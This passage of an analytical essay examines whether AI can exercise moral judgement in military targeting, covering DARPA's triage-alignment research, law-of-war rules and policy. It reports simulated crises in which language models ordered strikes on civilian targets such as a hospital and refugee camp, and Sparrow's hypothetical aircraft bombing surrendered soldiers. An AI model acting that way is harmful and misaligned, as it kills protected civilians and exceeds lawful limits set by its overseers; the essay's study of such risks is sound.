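In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used this idea in an argument against autonomous weapons. In outline, it runs:

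1. Moral judgement cannot be fully stated as rules that someone without it could follow.
2. A machine can do only what its makers have stated as rules.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

They also have a second argument, about acting for the right reasons, which does not depend on this one.

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that a targeting system may correctly identify enemy soldiers as lawful targets and still miss a reason not to shoot them. Their example is the "naked soldier", an enemy whom a rifleman finds bathing or enjoying the sunshine. They argue that nobody could train a system on every detail that might make a soldier hesitate, but people can notice something that matters even when they are not looking for it.

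Wood and Rebera still see a use for automated systems, because they treat judgement as a resource that runs low with fatigue and overload. A commander who expects attacks on several fronts at once might sensibly let a system shoot down incoming missiles, to save her judgement for decisions that need it more. Deciding when to do so also takes judgement. They compare a skilled operator to an animal handler, who cannot explain how the animal's mind works but can tell when it is about to misbehave.

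### The reply from machine learning

The second step is the weak one. It was roughly true of early systems, whose makers wrote out decision trees by hand, but it does not describe systems that learn. To train one, engineers give it examples and use a procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers until its outputs fit them. The finished system responds to patterns that nobody wrote down and perhaps nobody can describe. Wood and Rebera say this themselves when they explain why such systems are opaque.

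A trained model can be described as a set of rules, because each output follows from arithmetic that a patient clerk with no moral sense could in principle do. A defender of the argument could use this description to support the second step, but that would weaken the first. McDowell's claim that no code could succeed is persuasive for codes that a person might write and read, but much less obvious for one that is billions of numbers long and fitted to an enormous number of human choices.

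Wood and Rebera also say that if these human capacities could be codified, someone would probably have coded them by now. Even if that is true, machines may still be able to learn what people cannot codify.

Kant's regress is a problem for people as well as machines, because people cannot follow an endless series of rules either. They acquire judgement through practice, example and correction. In the Aristotelian tradition that Wood and Rebera draw on, moral education likewise means forming habits of action and feeling, not memorising rules. Training a model differs in many ways, notably in that the model may feel nothing, but the regress does not show that these differences prevent a model from choosing well.

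There are better reasons to doubt that a machine can supply judgement. A model learns from the examples it is given, including the mistakes in them, and the situations that most need judgement tend to be rare. It is also hard to find out what a model has learned, because its workings are opaque. A model that never selects bathing soldiers as targets may have learned to recognise their helplessness, or only the presence of water.

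Wood and Rebera also argue that, whatever machines can do, people are extremely good at seeing what matters in a situation, or can become so with training. This is an empirical claim, and the evidence on professional judgement is too mixed to take it for granted. The argument from codifiability therefore does not prove that machines cannot supply judgement. How well a particular system does needs to be tested, which is hard when choices have no agreed answer.

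### In the Moment: triage decisions on which experts disagree

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set out to solve that problem with a programme called In the Moment. Its launch statement, *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), defines difficult decisions as those on which trusted decision-makers disagree and which have no right answer. Software that makes such decisions therefore cannot be evaluated in the usual way, by checking it against an answer key. Matt Turek, who managed the programme, also ruled out giving the software one fixed attitude to risk, because a commander's intent changes from one situation to the next.

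DARPA borrowed its method for In the Moment from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about exactly where an organ ends, so researchers compare the outlines an algorithm draws with the range of outlines that experts draw. If the algorithm's outlines regularly fall within that range, the researchers count it as comparable to a person. In the Moment was to compare a machine's decisions with experts' decisions in the same way. This method can reveal a machine whose choices no expert would make, but it cannot detect a fault that the experts share.

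The first subject was triage, deciding whom to treat first when there are more casualties than medics can handle. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, tested whether language models would change their triage choices to match a stated priority. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 scenarios around six attributes, including fairness, aversion to risk and "moral desert" (favouring patients who have behaved better). For each scenario, the model received a short definition of one attribute and an instruction to decide as someone high or low in it would.

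The researchers used four small open models: Falcon 7B, Mistral 7B, and the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Without any instruction, the larger Llama model matched the "high" answer 49 per cent of the time and the "low" answer 51 per cent. With instructions, it gave the intended answer 80 per cent of the time for high targets and 76 per cent for low ones. The researchers then sampled each model several times under both the high and the low instruction, and counted each answer given under the opposite instruction as a vote against that answer. This raised the larger Llama model's scores to 83 and 86 per cent. Falcon hardly responded to the instructions, scoring 58 per cent on high targets and 39 per cent on low ones, close to its results without them. The extra sampling left it just below 50 per cent on both.

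*ALIGN* (2025) gives an example of how such an instruction changes a choice. A thief and the person who tried to stop him are both injured. With no instruction, the software chose to treat the thief first because his injuries were worse. When set to high moral desert, it chose to treat the other person first and cited that person's greater "moral merit".

These results bear on the argument about codifiability because nobody gave the models a rule for each scenario. The models received a general description of fairness and had to apply it to a new case, which is the step that Kant thought no rule could supply. The cases were easy, however. The scenario writers assigned the labels themselves, with at least one colleague checking them, and meant the match between answers and attributes to be obvious to people. In Hart's terms, the models mostly handled the settled core of words like "fair",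 and the experiment did not test them on cases where people disagree about what fairness requires. Researchers also specified the payoffs, and the models applied them rather than choosing their own priorities, much as Goldfarb and Lindsay would expect.

Later work dealt with real people's priorities, which are seldom simply high or low. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) adapted existing datasets to test whether models can follow trade-offs between several values at any chosen level. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team measured the priorities of individual decision-makers. The team combined psychological questionnaires with short scenarios, each designed to bring out one attribute, such as how far a medic tries to save the greatest number of lives. They recorded each attribute as a spread of tendencies instead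 of a single score, then measured how closely the AI's pattern of choices matched the person's. An accurate profile would need about 30 to 50 such scenarios for each person, so they used fewer and filled in the rest statistically.

Cohn and colleagues assume that these priorities stay stable while behaviour changes with the situation. A medic who wants to save the most lives may first treat patients who are likely to survive and treat the worst injured later. McDowell would probably object that such a profile records how someone has tended to choose, whereas judgement includes recognising when that tendency would be a mistake.

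The programme's main results so far concern trust. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report on 64 American military medical staff. Most were probably combat medics, who made up 52 of the 75 people recruited. The researchers measured each person's priorities, then showed them decisions by AI systems that matched those priorities to varying degrees. Given a choice between a system set to match human priorities and a baseline system, participants chose the matched one 85 per cent of the time. Closer alignment also raised trust ratings, but only slightly. The correlation between alignment and trust was about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust.

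Neither figure shows that the choices were good. One attribute was how strongly a medic favours casualties from his or her own unit. A medic with that bias would presumably trust a machine that shared it, but the patients might not trust that machine. The choice was also forced, so the 85 per cent does not show how often participants would have preferred to keep the decision themselves.

Britain ran a similar trial in October 2025, at Colchester and Brize Norton. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, an account by Dstl, the British defence laboratory involved, gives no figures. Participants worked through triage cases on a desktop and in virtual reality. They then reviewed decisions attributed to another medic, said whether they would delegate to that medic, and learned only afterwards that the decisions were an AI's. This is a fair way to test whether people prefer a style of deciding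 like their own, but it does not show how they would feel about handing over a patient to something they knew was a machine.

The programme aims to do more than advise. DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024) describes algorithms that people trust to decide independently in difficult domains. The second phase began in April 2025 and aims at "human-off-the-loop" delegation, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by the contractor Kitware. DARPA had planned to move on to mass casualties, but Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes a second phase on cybersecurity, with a target of raising the share of human decisions delegated to AI from 60 to 85 per cent. In Kitware's design, a language model scores each option against the chosen attributes and a separate statistical step picks one. This makes the reasoning easier to inspect, although scoring a patient's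 "merit" is already a value judgement.

A target for delegation is worth meeting only if people delegate when they should. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that whether it is rational to delegate to a machine depends on how accurate it is, what actions it can take, and how far it shares one's values. For example, a triage system with the right priorities could still misclassify a wound. Trusting a machine with whatever problem arises would require near-perfect alignment and complete trust in its accuracy, which are both rare.

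Johnson argues in an article for CSIS, a Washington research institute, that software aligned with how its users make decisions may still reduce the role of human "genius" where it is most needed, and so leave commanders less ready for surprises. The published results from In the Moment do not test this, because they measure short-term reactions to a machine's decisions, not changes in medics' own skills over years.

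### Language models in simulated wars

Tests of how language models choose targets give more cause for concern. They also matter more immediately, because the Pentagon is already paying for tools that use these models. Its Thunderforge project, awarded in March 2025 to a team that includes Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft, is meant to draft operational plans and try out courses of action in automated war games.

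*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated crises run with three models, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each run, six copies of the same model played six unnamed countries for 14 turns. Each turn, a country could take up to three actions from a list of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Fifteen of the actions were strikes. Five were on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as bridges and power stations, and five on purely civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

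All three models ordered strikes on civilian targets:

| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

A run could include up to 252 actions, with six countries each taking three actions in each of 14 turns, so civilian strikes were a small share of the total but still far too many for a planning tool. The models also became more destructive as the crises went on. Drinkall gave each dual-use and civilian target an estimate of civilian casualties, taken from real attacks, and the average estimate for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

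The ban on attacking a refugee camp is a clear rule, so a model that orders such a strike has failed at something simpler than judgement. The dual-use strikes in this test are closer to the cases that rules leave open. A bridge may be a lawful target one day and not the next, depending on who is using it and what else is nearby. The simulation left out most of those details, so Drinkall could count the strikes but not say which were reasonable.

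The set-up may have made the models look worse than they are. Half the listed actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. He also had no human players for comparison, so we don't know whether officers given the same list would have avoided the refugee camp or ordered fewer strikes on bridges. With 30 runs per model, some of the differences between models are also uncertain. Only LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 differed by a statistically reliable amount in the number of civilian strikes, and no models differed reliably in dual-use strikes.

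Drinkall describes another test for legal risk, a 2025 study in which Mavi and colleagues gave models openly unlawful targeting orders and checked whether the models refused. This is a useful minimum, but a model that refuses a blunt order to bomb a hospital might still drift towards similar strikes over a long crisis in which nobody gives such an order.

More capable models have replaced all those in these experiments, and some of the results may no longer hold. Hu and colleagues tested triage on small models that were already modest in 2024, and newer ones may well follow a stated priority more reliably. The rate of civilian strikes may also have fallen, since better training can teach a model to avoid a target labelled as a refugee camp, but that is a guess until someone repeats the simulations. Newer models would do less to resolve the difficulty with the dual-use strikes. If one ordered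 ten such strikes per run instead of seventeen, nobody could say whether its judgement had improved without more detail about each target. Drinkall suggests comparing the models' targeting decisions with those of people, which would at least show where the two differ.

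## Does the law of war require a human to decide?

Even if tests one day show that software makes some targeting decisions as well as officers do, the law of war might still require a person to make them. The most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its drafters assumed that attackers would be human, and the text contains no rule on decisions made by machines. The United States never ratified the treaty, but it accepts proportionality and several of the other rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

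### Identifying a lawful target

Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and its destruction or capture offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A house may therefore be a lawful target while the enemy uses it as a headquarters and protected again once the enemy has left.

Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for houses, schools and other objects that normally serve civilian purposes. Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough. Attackers are almost never certain, so if the slightest doubt counted, they could hardly attack at all. Britain set out a more workable test, though not a numerical one, when it ratified the treaty. It declared that it would apply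 the presumption about people only where "substantial doubt" remained after an assessment of the information.

The system's figure of 85 per cent for the building beside the clinic leaves a 15 per cent chance that the building is not a command post. Whether this counts as doubt depends partly on how reliable the figure is and how easily the commander could improve on it. If two minutes with a drone would establish what the building is, a commander who struck without looking would struggle to argue that she had done enough to verify the target.

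Article 57 makes this duty to check explicit. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
- take all feasible precautions, when choosing weapons and methods, to avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it;
- refrain from launching an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive.

Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least.

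"Feasible" generally means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones, so deciding what is feasible also takes judgement. The commander considering a strike near the clinic could use a smaller bomb, send the drone round again or wait for the patients to leave. But a smaller bomb might fail to destroy the post, and the post might move while she waits. She has to decide which of these precautions is worth the risk.

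### Why no formula yields "excessive"

To apply the proportionality rule, a commander compares the civilian harm expected from an attack with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both are expectations, so the outcome does not determine whether the attack was lawful. If a commander reasonably expected two deaths but ten people die because a bus unexpectedly turns into the street, the commander has not broken the rule. An attack expected to kill fifty civilians for a trivial gain breaks it even if the bomb fails to explode.

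To turn the rule into a formula, the staff would need a number for the harm, a number for the advantage and a ratio at which the harm becomes excessive.

The harm is the easiest to estimate. Between 2 and 12 civilians may be near the building, so the staff could use the midpoint of 7 or, to be cautious, plan for 12. They would also have to include injuries and damage to the clinic, which the treaty counts. If the blast cuts off the clinic's electricity, patients may die the following week, and lawyers disagree about how far ahead a commander has to look.

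The advantage depends on what the command post is doing. If it is directing an assault on the commander's troops, destroying it could save dozens of them. If the enemy has two spare posts, destroying this one may cause only twenty minutes of confusion. The staff also have to allow for the chance that there is no command post.

Suppose they nevertheless agree that the strike would probably kill seven civilians and save forty soldiers. The treaty sets no exchange rate between civilian and military lives, and many military advantages, such as delaying the enemy by an hour, are not measured in lives. An army could choose an exchange rate and have software apply it to every strike. But choosing the rate would itself be the judgement that the rule requires, and a rate that seemed right for one battle might be indefensible in the next.

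Jessica Dorsey, a lawyer at Utrecht University who wrote the HCSS policy note on proportionality, argues that this difficulty is intentional because so much is at stake. She bases this on conversations with senior military legal advisers.

Even without a formula, some answers are indefensible. Killing twelve civilians to destroy a post with two spares would be excessive on almost any view, while killing two to stop a major assault probably would not be. But the commander's information is consistent with both situations.

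### The reasonable commander standard

To avoid relying on hindsight, courts usually ask whether a reasonable commander, with the information then available, could have decided the same way. This test allows more than one acceptable answer, so two commanders might make opposite choices about the clinic and both pass.

The standard comes from a 1948 trial at Nuremberg. Lothar Rendulic, a German general, had devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark as he retreated because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him, but they did not. The judges concluded in hindsight that the destruction had been unnecessary, but they acquitted him on that charge because he had honestly judged the situation as it appeared to him at the time.

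Later lawyers asked that a commander's judgement be reasonable as well as honest. In 2000 a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN tribunal on the former Yugoslavia. It said that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably value military advantage and civilian harm differently, and proposed using the values that a "reasonable military commander" would assign. In 2003 the tribunal convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The tribunal's test for proportionality was whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

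A commander who uses decision support software therefore has to make reasonable use of its output, which raises the question of how much she needs to know about the software.

### What should a commander check?

Commanders have always relied on information they cannot verify themselves. But a commander can ask a scout how close she was and whether she saw the radio masts herself. If a system learned from examples, its operator may not be able to find out why it rated a building at 85 per cent.

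The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a set of observations on a report by researcher Arthur Holland Michel, describes two further problems. Systems that learn from data are more likely to fail in ways that nobody could have anticipated in testing. They may also combine several analyses that people used to do separately, so the user's only real decision is whether to trust the result.

A reasonable commander does not need to understand the arithmetic inside the system, any more than she needs to understand how a scout's eyes work. It would be more useful for her to know what the system counts as a command post, whether anyone has tested it in similar conditions, and how often it is wrong when it gives a score of 85 per cent. She also needs to know where the supporting evidence came from, because an analyst who confirms the score from the same radio intercepts the system used has not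 given her a second source.

The ICRC considers it unlikely that a commander who relies solely on one system's output has met the duty to assess the available information. It recommends that users be able to understand and challenge the output, compare it with another source and take enough time to deliberate. It notes that slowing down, which soldiers call "tactical patience", is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties. But one of the main reasons armies buy such systems is to decide faster.

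Dorsey is concerned with the weighing as well as the facts. A system's early estimate of casualties may distort a commander's later ones, just as a careless guess by the staff can. Commanders who repeatedly accept recommendations may also lose the ability to do the weighing themselves. The legal standard assumes a trained and competent commander, so this loss would undermine both the standard and the decision. Dorsey also rejects the common assumption that errors in decision support are harmless because a person will catch them. If a system produces so many targets that the staff skip verification, nobody can catch the errors.

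Dorsey identifies risks but does not measure how often they occur. She also overstates one of them when she writes that deterministic data processing leaves no room for uncertainty. As the ICRC explains, systems based on machine learning work with probabilities. Their output can include a measure of uncertainty, but the user may not know whether to trust it.

Good software could also make the standard more demanding. If an army has a reliable program for detecting civilians, an officer who does not consult it may have failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The danger is that officers and courts come to regard following the software as reasonable in itself, even if no one has shown that it is reliable.

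### Does the decision-maker have to be a person?

The ICRC holds that humans must make the legal determinations, such as whether an object is a lawful target and whether the expected harm would be excessive. They may use software to inform these determinations but not to make them. In the ICRC's words, "It is humans, not machines, that comply with and implement these rules." The best support in the treaty text is Article 57, which places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". People can understand these duties and stand trial for breaching them.

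Article 57 does not specify when a person must decide or in how much detail, which weakens this reading. A naval officer might authorise a defensive system to shoot down any missile that approaches her ship in the next hour. She has planned and decided upon the use of force, although she may never see the missile. Article 57 is better evidence that people must be responsible for the legal assessment than that a person must assess every target separately.

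The law can also be read as requiring states to achieve certain results while letting them choose the means. States are the parties to the treaty, and in Article 1 they undertake to respect it and ensure respect for it. Many of its rules describe what must not happen to civilians without mentioning who decides. If a state's software distinguished soldiers from civilians more accurately than its officers did, forbidding the software to protect civilians would seem perverse.

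This argument is fairly strong for distinction, which depends on facts that investigators can sometimes establish afterwards. It is much weaker for proportionality, because, as with DARPA's triage cases, there are no established correct answers to check decisions against. Article 57 also imposes duties of conduct, so a good record over a thousand strikes does not excuse failing to check the next building if checking it was feasible.

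Supporters of this reading could reply that software might carry out the checks too, and that a court could ask whether a reasonable commander could have made the software's choice. The reasonable commander standard does not rule out this use. But the court would still have to identify the people who planned or decided upon the attack, because they hold the duties in Article 57.

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual falls between the two readings. It treats distinction and proportionality as obligations of the people who use a weapon, not of the weapon itself. Those people can therefore meet their obligations partly by setting limits before they activate the weapon.

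Anna Rosalie Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, proposes a broader change in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025). She accepts that the rules mainly address states and seldom mention a human decision-maker, with Article 57 as one of the few clear exceptions. She argues that lawyers have filled the gap with an idealised person who reasons without emotion or bias and stays in control of the technology. Companies can then easily present software as the better decision-maker, because it seems to have even less emotion and bias.

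Greipl argues that people and software shape each other. Developers build their own assumptions into a system, and the system then influences what its users notice and trust. Her example is software that looks for threats by analysing how people walk. It may flag a disabled civilian whose gait did not appear in the training data, and a soldier who shares the developers' assumptions may not notice the mistake. Giving the soldier more time would help, but probably not enough. She therefore wants lawyers to examine human choices throughout a system's life, from the decision to invest in it to the review after its use.

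Article 36 of the treaty offers some support for this approach, because it requires states to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare while they are still studying, developing or acquiring them. But Greipl's proposal is more a programme for research than a reading of the existing rules, and it does not specify who must do what. A commander with ten minutes to decide cannot reconsider the whole history of the software. Spreading responsibility over everyone who worked on it may also make it harder for a court to hold any of them to account.

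The treaty's wording best supports requiring people to plan and authorise attacks, with enough knowledge and time to carry out the legal assessment. It does not clearly require a separate human decision about every target.

### Command responsibility

A commander who orders an unlawful strike is responsible for her own act. Command responsibility is a separate doctrine that covers superiors' failures to act. Under Article 86, superiors are responsible if they knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude, that a subordinate was breaking or about to break the rules, and they did not take all feasible measures within their power. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent breaches, suppress them where necessary and report them.

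The people who use the software are subordinates in this sense, but the software itself is not, because it cannot commit a crime. If a colonel learns that his analysts approve every target on a list without looking at the evidence, he has reason to suspect that unlawful attacks will follow, and he has to step in.

Criminal liability also has a high threshold. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a crime only if the attacker launches it knowing that the civilian harm would be "clearly excessive". A commander misled by a faulty score may therefore have committed no crime, although her state may still owe compensation if the attack broke the treaty. These legal rules do not settle whether anyone is morally to blame.

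### The American policy

Many armed forces have policies on human judgement that go beyond the treaty's text. The main American one is Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, which the Pentagon issued in 2012. It reissued the directive in January 2023 with the core unchanged, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

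This phrase does not require a person to approve every target. American officials have described "appropriate" as a flexible term, because the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. A system that defends a ship against missiles may need less human involvement when it fires than one that hunts for vehicles in a town. The flexibility is sensible, but without a minimum level in the directive, a breach is hard to prove.

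The directive also applies only to weapon systems, not to decision support in general. It does not cover a program that ranks buildings for a planning staff unless the program is part of a weapon. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that even the boundaries of the term "autonomous weapon" are in dispute.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the department met it. A week after the order, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that he was concerned about a rushed rewrite. He asked what the department would do to limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise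 judgement.

Other Pentagon documents point towards more automation. Its AI strategy of January 2026 calls for AI agents to support battle management and decisions, and for contracts that let the department use AI models for any lawful purpose. Under such contracts, a supplier's own restrictions no longer add to the legal limits, so what the law requires matters more.

In April 2026 the Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine. Bloomberg reviewed the document for a report published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter describes a future move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply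 those guidelines.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the new chapter, which concerns future systems. But the statement describes current practice, which can change more easily than a treaty.

### Australia and Britain

Australia's policy on military AI, published in March 2026, covers more than weapons but gives commanders less specific guidance. It requires lawful use (including Article 36 reviews), adherence to a set of values, and controls proportionate to the risk. According to an article on The Cove, published Australian doctrine does not yet state what standard a commander must meet when AI recommends a target.

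The article illustrates the gap with a strike decision that an Australian commander faces at 2.47 am. An ally's software has recommended a target with a confidence of 0.94, based on sixteen hours of surveillance by analysts she has never met. She has ninety seconds to decide, and her lawyer has thirty seconds to advise her. She has to ask whether Australia's standard or the ally's applies, and she makes up a procedure because none exists for answering that question.

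The author suggests several remedies a unit could try. The lawyer could ask whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful, where the data came from, and what the commander would ask if she had ten more seconds. The unit could require a second officer to approve strikes above a certain level of risk. Staff could also flag recommendations from recently updated models for review after the strike. These are one writer's proposals, not Australian policy, but they explain what "appropriate" judgement could mean in practice, which the official phrases do not.

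A state may have reviewed a decision support system under Article 36 when buying it, but retraining the model can change how the system behaves. Legal scholars disagree about whether such a change requires another review.

Britain's wording is close to that of the American directive. The Cove reports that a 2024 British policy requires "appropriate human oversight" of military AI, and that an earlier document refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Oversight could mean watching a system and stepping in when it goes wrong, whereas the American directive refers to judgement about the use of force. In practice, the difference may depend more on training and the time available than on the wording.

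### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Decisions in the talks require consensus, so a few governments can block a binding rule.

From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts worked on a draft text. The version under discussion in March 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over autonomous weapons, according to ThePrint, an Indian news site. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, from the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will, describes disagreements at consultations earlier that year. Some participants wanted to restore language on predictability, traceability and reliability, and one delegation wanted to ban systems that do not allow for such control. According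 to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

The report went to the convention's Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries supported such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune.

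On 21 November the conference agreed on a compromise that gives the experts two more years to develop an instrument and lets them recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, which 163 states had called for in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. One campaigner accused the conference of "pushing the can down the road", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

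Even a binding treaty along these lines would probably not cover most decision support. A November 2024 draft, which Dorsey quotes, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a system that can identify or select a target and engage it "without intervention by a human user". The March 2026 version had a similar limit. If software proposes a building as a target and an officer approves the strike, a human has intervened, even if the officer looked at the screen for only a few seconds.

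This boundary might let armies easily avoid the new requirement for human judgement and control. They could add an approval button to an autonomous weapon and argue that it was no longer autonomous. The officer who presses the button would still have the existing duties to verify targets and weigh civilian harm.

Dorsey wants global discussions of military AI to cover decision support as well. She suggests holding them in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and in a global commission on responsible military AI that the Dutch government initiated. The General Assembly made a start in December 2024, when it adopted a resolution on artificial intelligence in the military domain as a whole. The resolution invited views on the subject but did not set rules for how an officer should use an AI recommendation.

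## Why might responsibility and legitimacy depend on a human decision-maker?

The law of war does not clearly require a person to decide about every target, and states could change it to require this or to make clear that it is not required. Whether they should do either depends partly on how well software performs and partly on whether some decisions would be wrong, or lack authority, unless a person made them.

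There are four main arguments for keeping a human decision-maker. Nobody could fairly be blamed for a machine's choices. A machine cannot kill for the right reasons. Only someone who holds public office can use force in the public's name. And when no rule settles a decision, a person has to take responsibility for it.

### Four kinds of legitimacy

A decision is legitimate if someone has made it rightfully, but people use the word in several senses. Suppose the commander strikes the building beside the clinic, destroys a command post and kills three patients. Her decision might be legitimate in any of these ways:

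- legally, if she had the authority to order the strike and complied with the law of war;
- morally, if she could justify it to the people it harmed as well as to her own side;
- democratically, if the public whose forces she commands has authorised her, through its institutions, to make such decisions and can call her to account;
- in the sense of public acceptance, if people in fact approve of it.

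Public acceptance depends on people's opinions, whereas the others are standards that a decision can meet or fail regardless of what people think. The public may support an unlawful strike on a hated enemy, or turn against a lawful one after seeing photographs of it. When Villar writes about legitimacy in war in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, she mostly means public acceptance. She describes legitimacy as the perception that a war's purpose is right, its conduct just and its outcome beneficial. She also cites research that found armed forces need civilians to see them taking "due care" to avoid harming the innocent.

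### The responsibility gap

The term "responsibility gap" dates from Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which argued that machines that learn break the link between control and responsibility. He says people are responsible only for what they control, meaning they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. A manufacturer passes control to a user by explaining how a product will behave. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down his house is therefore responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

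A learning machine fits neither case. Matthias imagines an office lift that keeps adjusting to traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn, and nobody in the building set it to leave him waiting. Such a machine learns by trial and error, so some mistakes are part of how it works rather than faults in its construction. Adding a human supervisor does not always help, because the machine may have more information than its operator or act too fast for the operator to follow.

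Matthias expected societies to keep using these machines and to need new moral and legal practices for them. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a stricter conclusion about war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would cost too much. Nothing has malfunctioned. In outline, he argues:

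1. It is ethical to use a weapon in war only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot, because the machine can make choices that they neither predicted nor controlled.
3. The commanding officer cannot, because her orders influence the machine's choices without determining them.
4. The machine cannot, because responsibility implies the possibility of punishment, and a machine that cannot suffer cannot undergo punishment.
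5. So it is unethical to use such a weapon.

Sparrow's argument applies only once a machine really chooses its targets. He thought the weapons of 2007 were still like long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order to fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. He compares machines that choose their targets to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them, but not mature enough to bear the blame for what they do.

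The comparison also suggests a reply to Sparrow, because when a child soldier kills civilians, most people blame the adults who armed the child. They blame them all the more because the child could not understand what killing means. Sparrow could answer that the adults are guilty of sending the child, not of that particular killing. Even so, a court could try the adults, and the victims' relatives could question them.

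### Who could answer for a machine?

Commanders already answer for people whose actions they cannot fully predict. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, gives the example of a US Navy captain who loses her command after her ship collides with another through negligence while she is asleep in her cabin. Filler thinks the navy removes such captains because they failed to build a crew that could act responsibly without constant supervision. He concludes that any gap in accountability for AI comes from institutions' choices, not from the technology.

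The analogy is limited because the navy can also discipline the officer who was on watch but cannot discipline an algorithm, and because losing a command is very different from being convicted of murder. A state can require an office-holder to explain a death, resign over it or compensate the family even if she could not have prevented it, but it cannot make her guilty of it. Sparrow's argument is therefore much more convincing about guilt than about these other ways of answering for a death.

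In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever autonomous machines do. A volunteer has less reason to complain of unfair treatment than an officer who never agreed. A defence minister who signs such a promise takes on a duty to answer for the machines, but she does not become guilty of killings she knew nothing about. The promise also achieves little if nobody enforces it.

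Responsibility can also be shared. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command already distributes it. In *Integrators at war*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) add "integrators", a group that most discussions overlook. These are the engineers, lawyers, project managers and others who fit a system into an existing organisation, working between the developers who build it and the leaders who use it.

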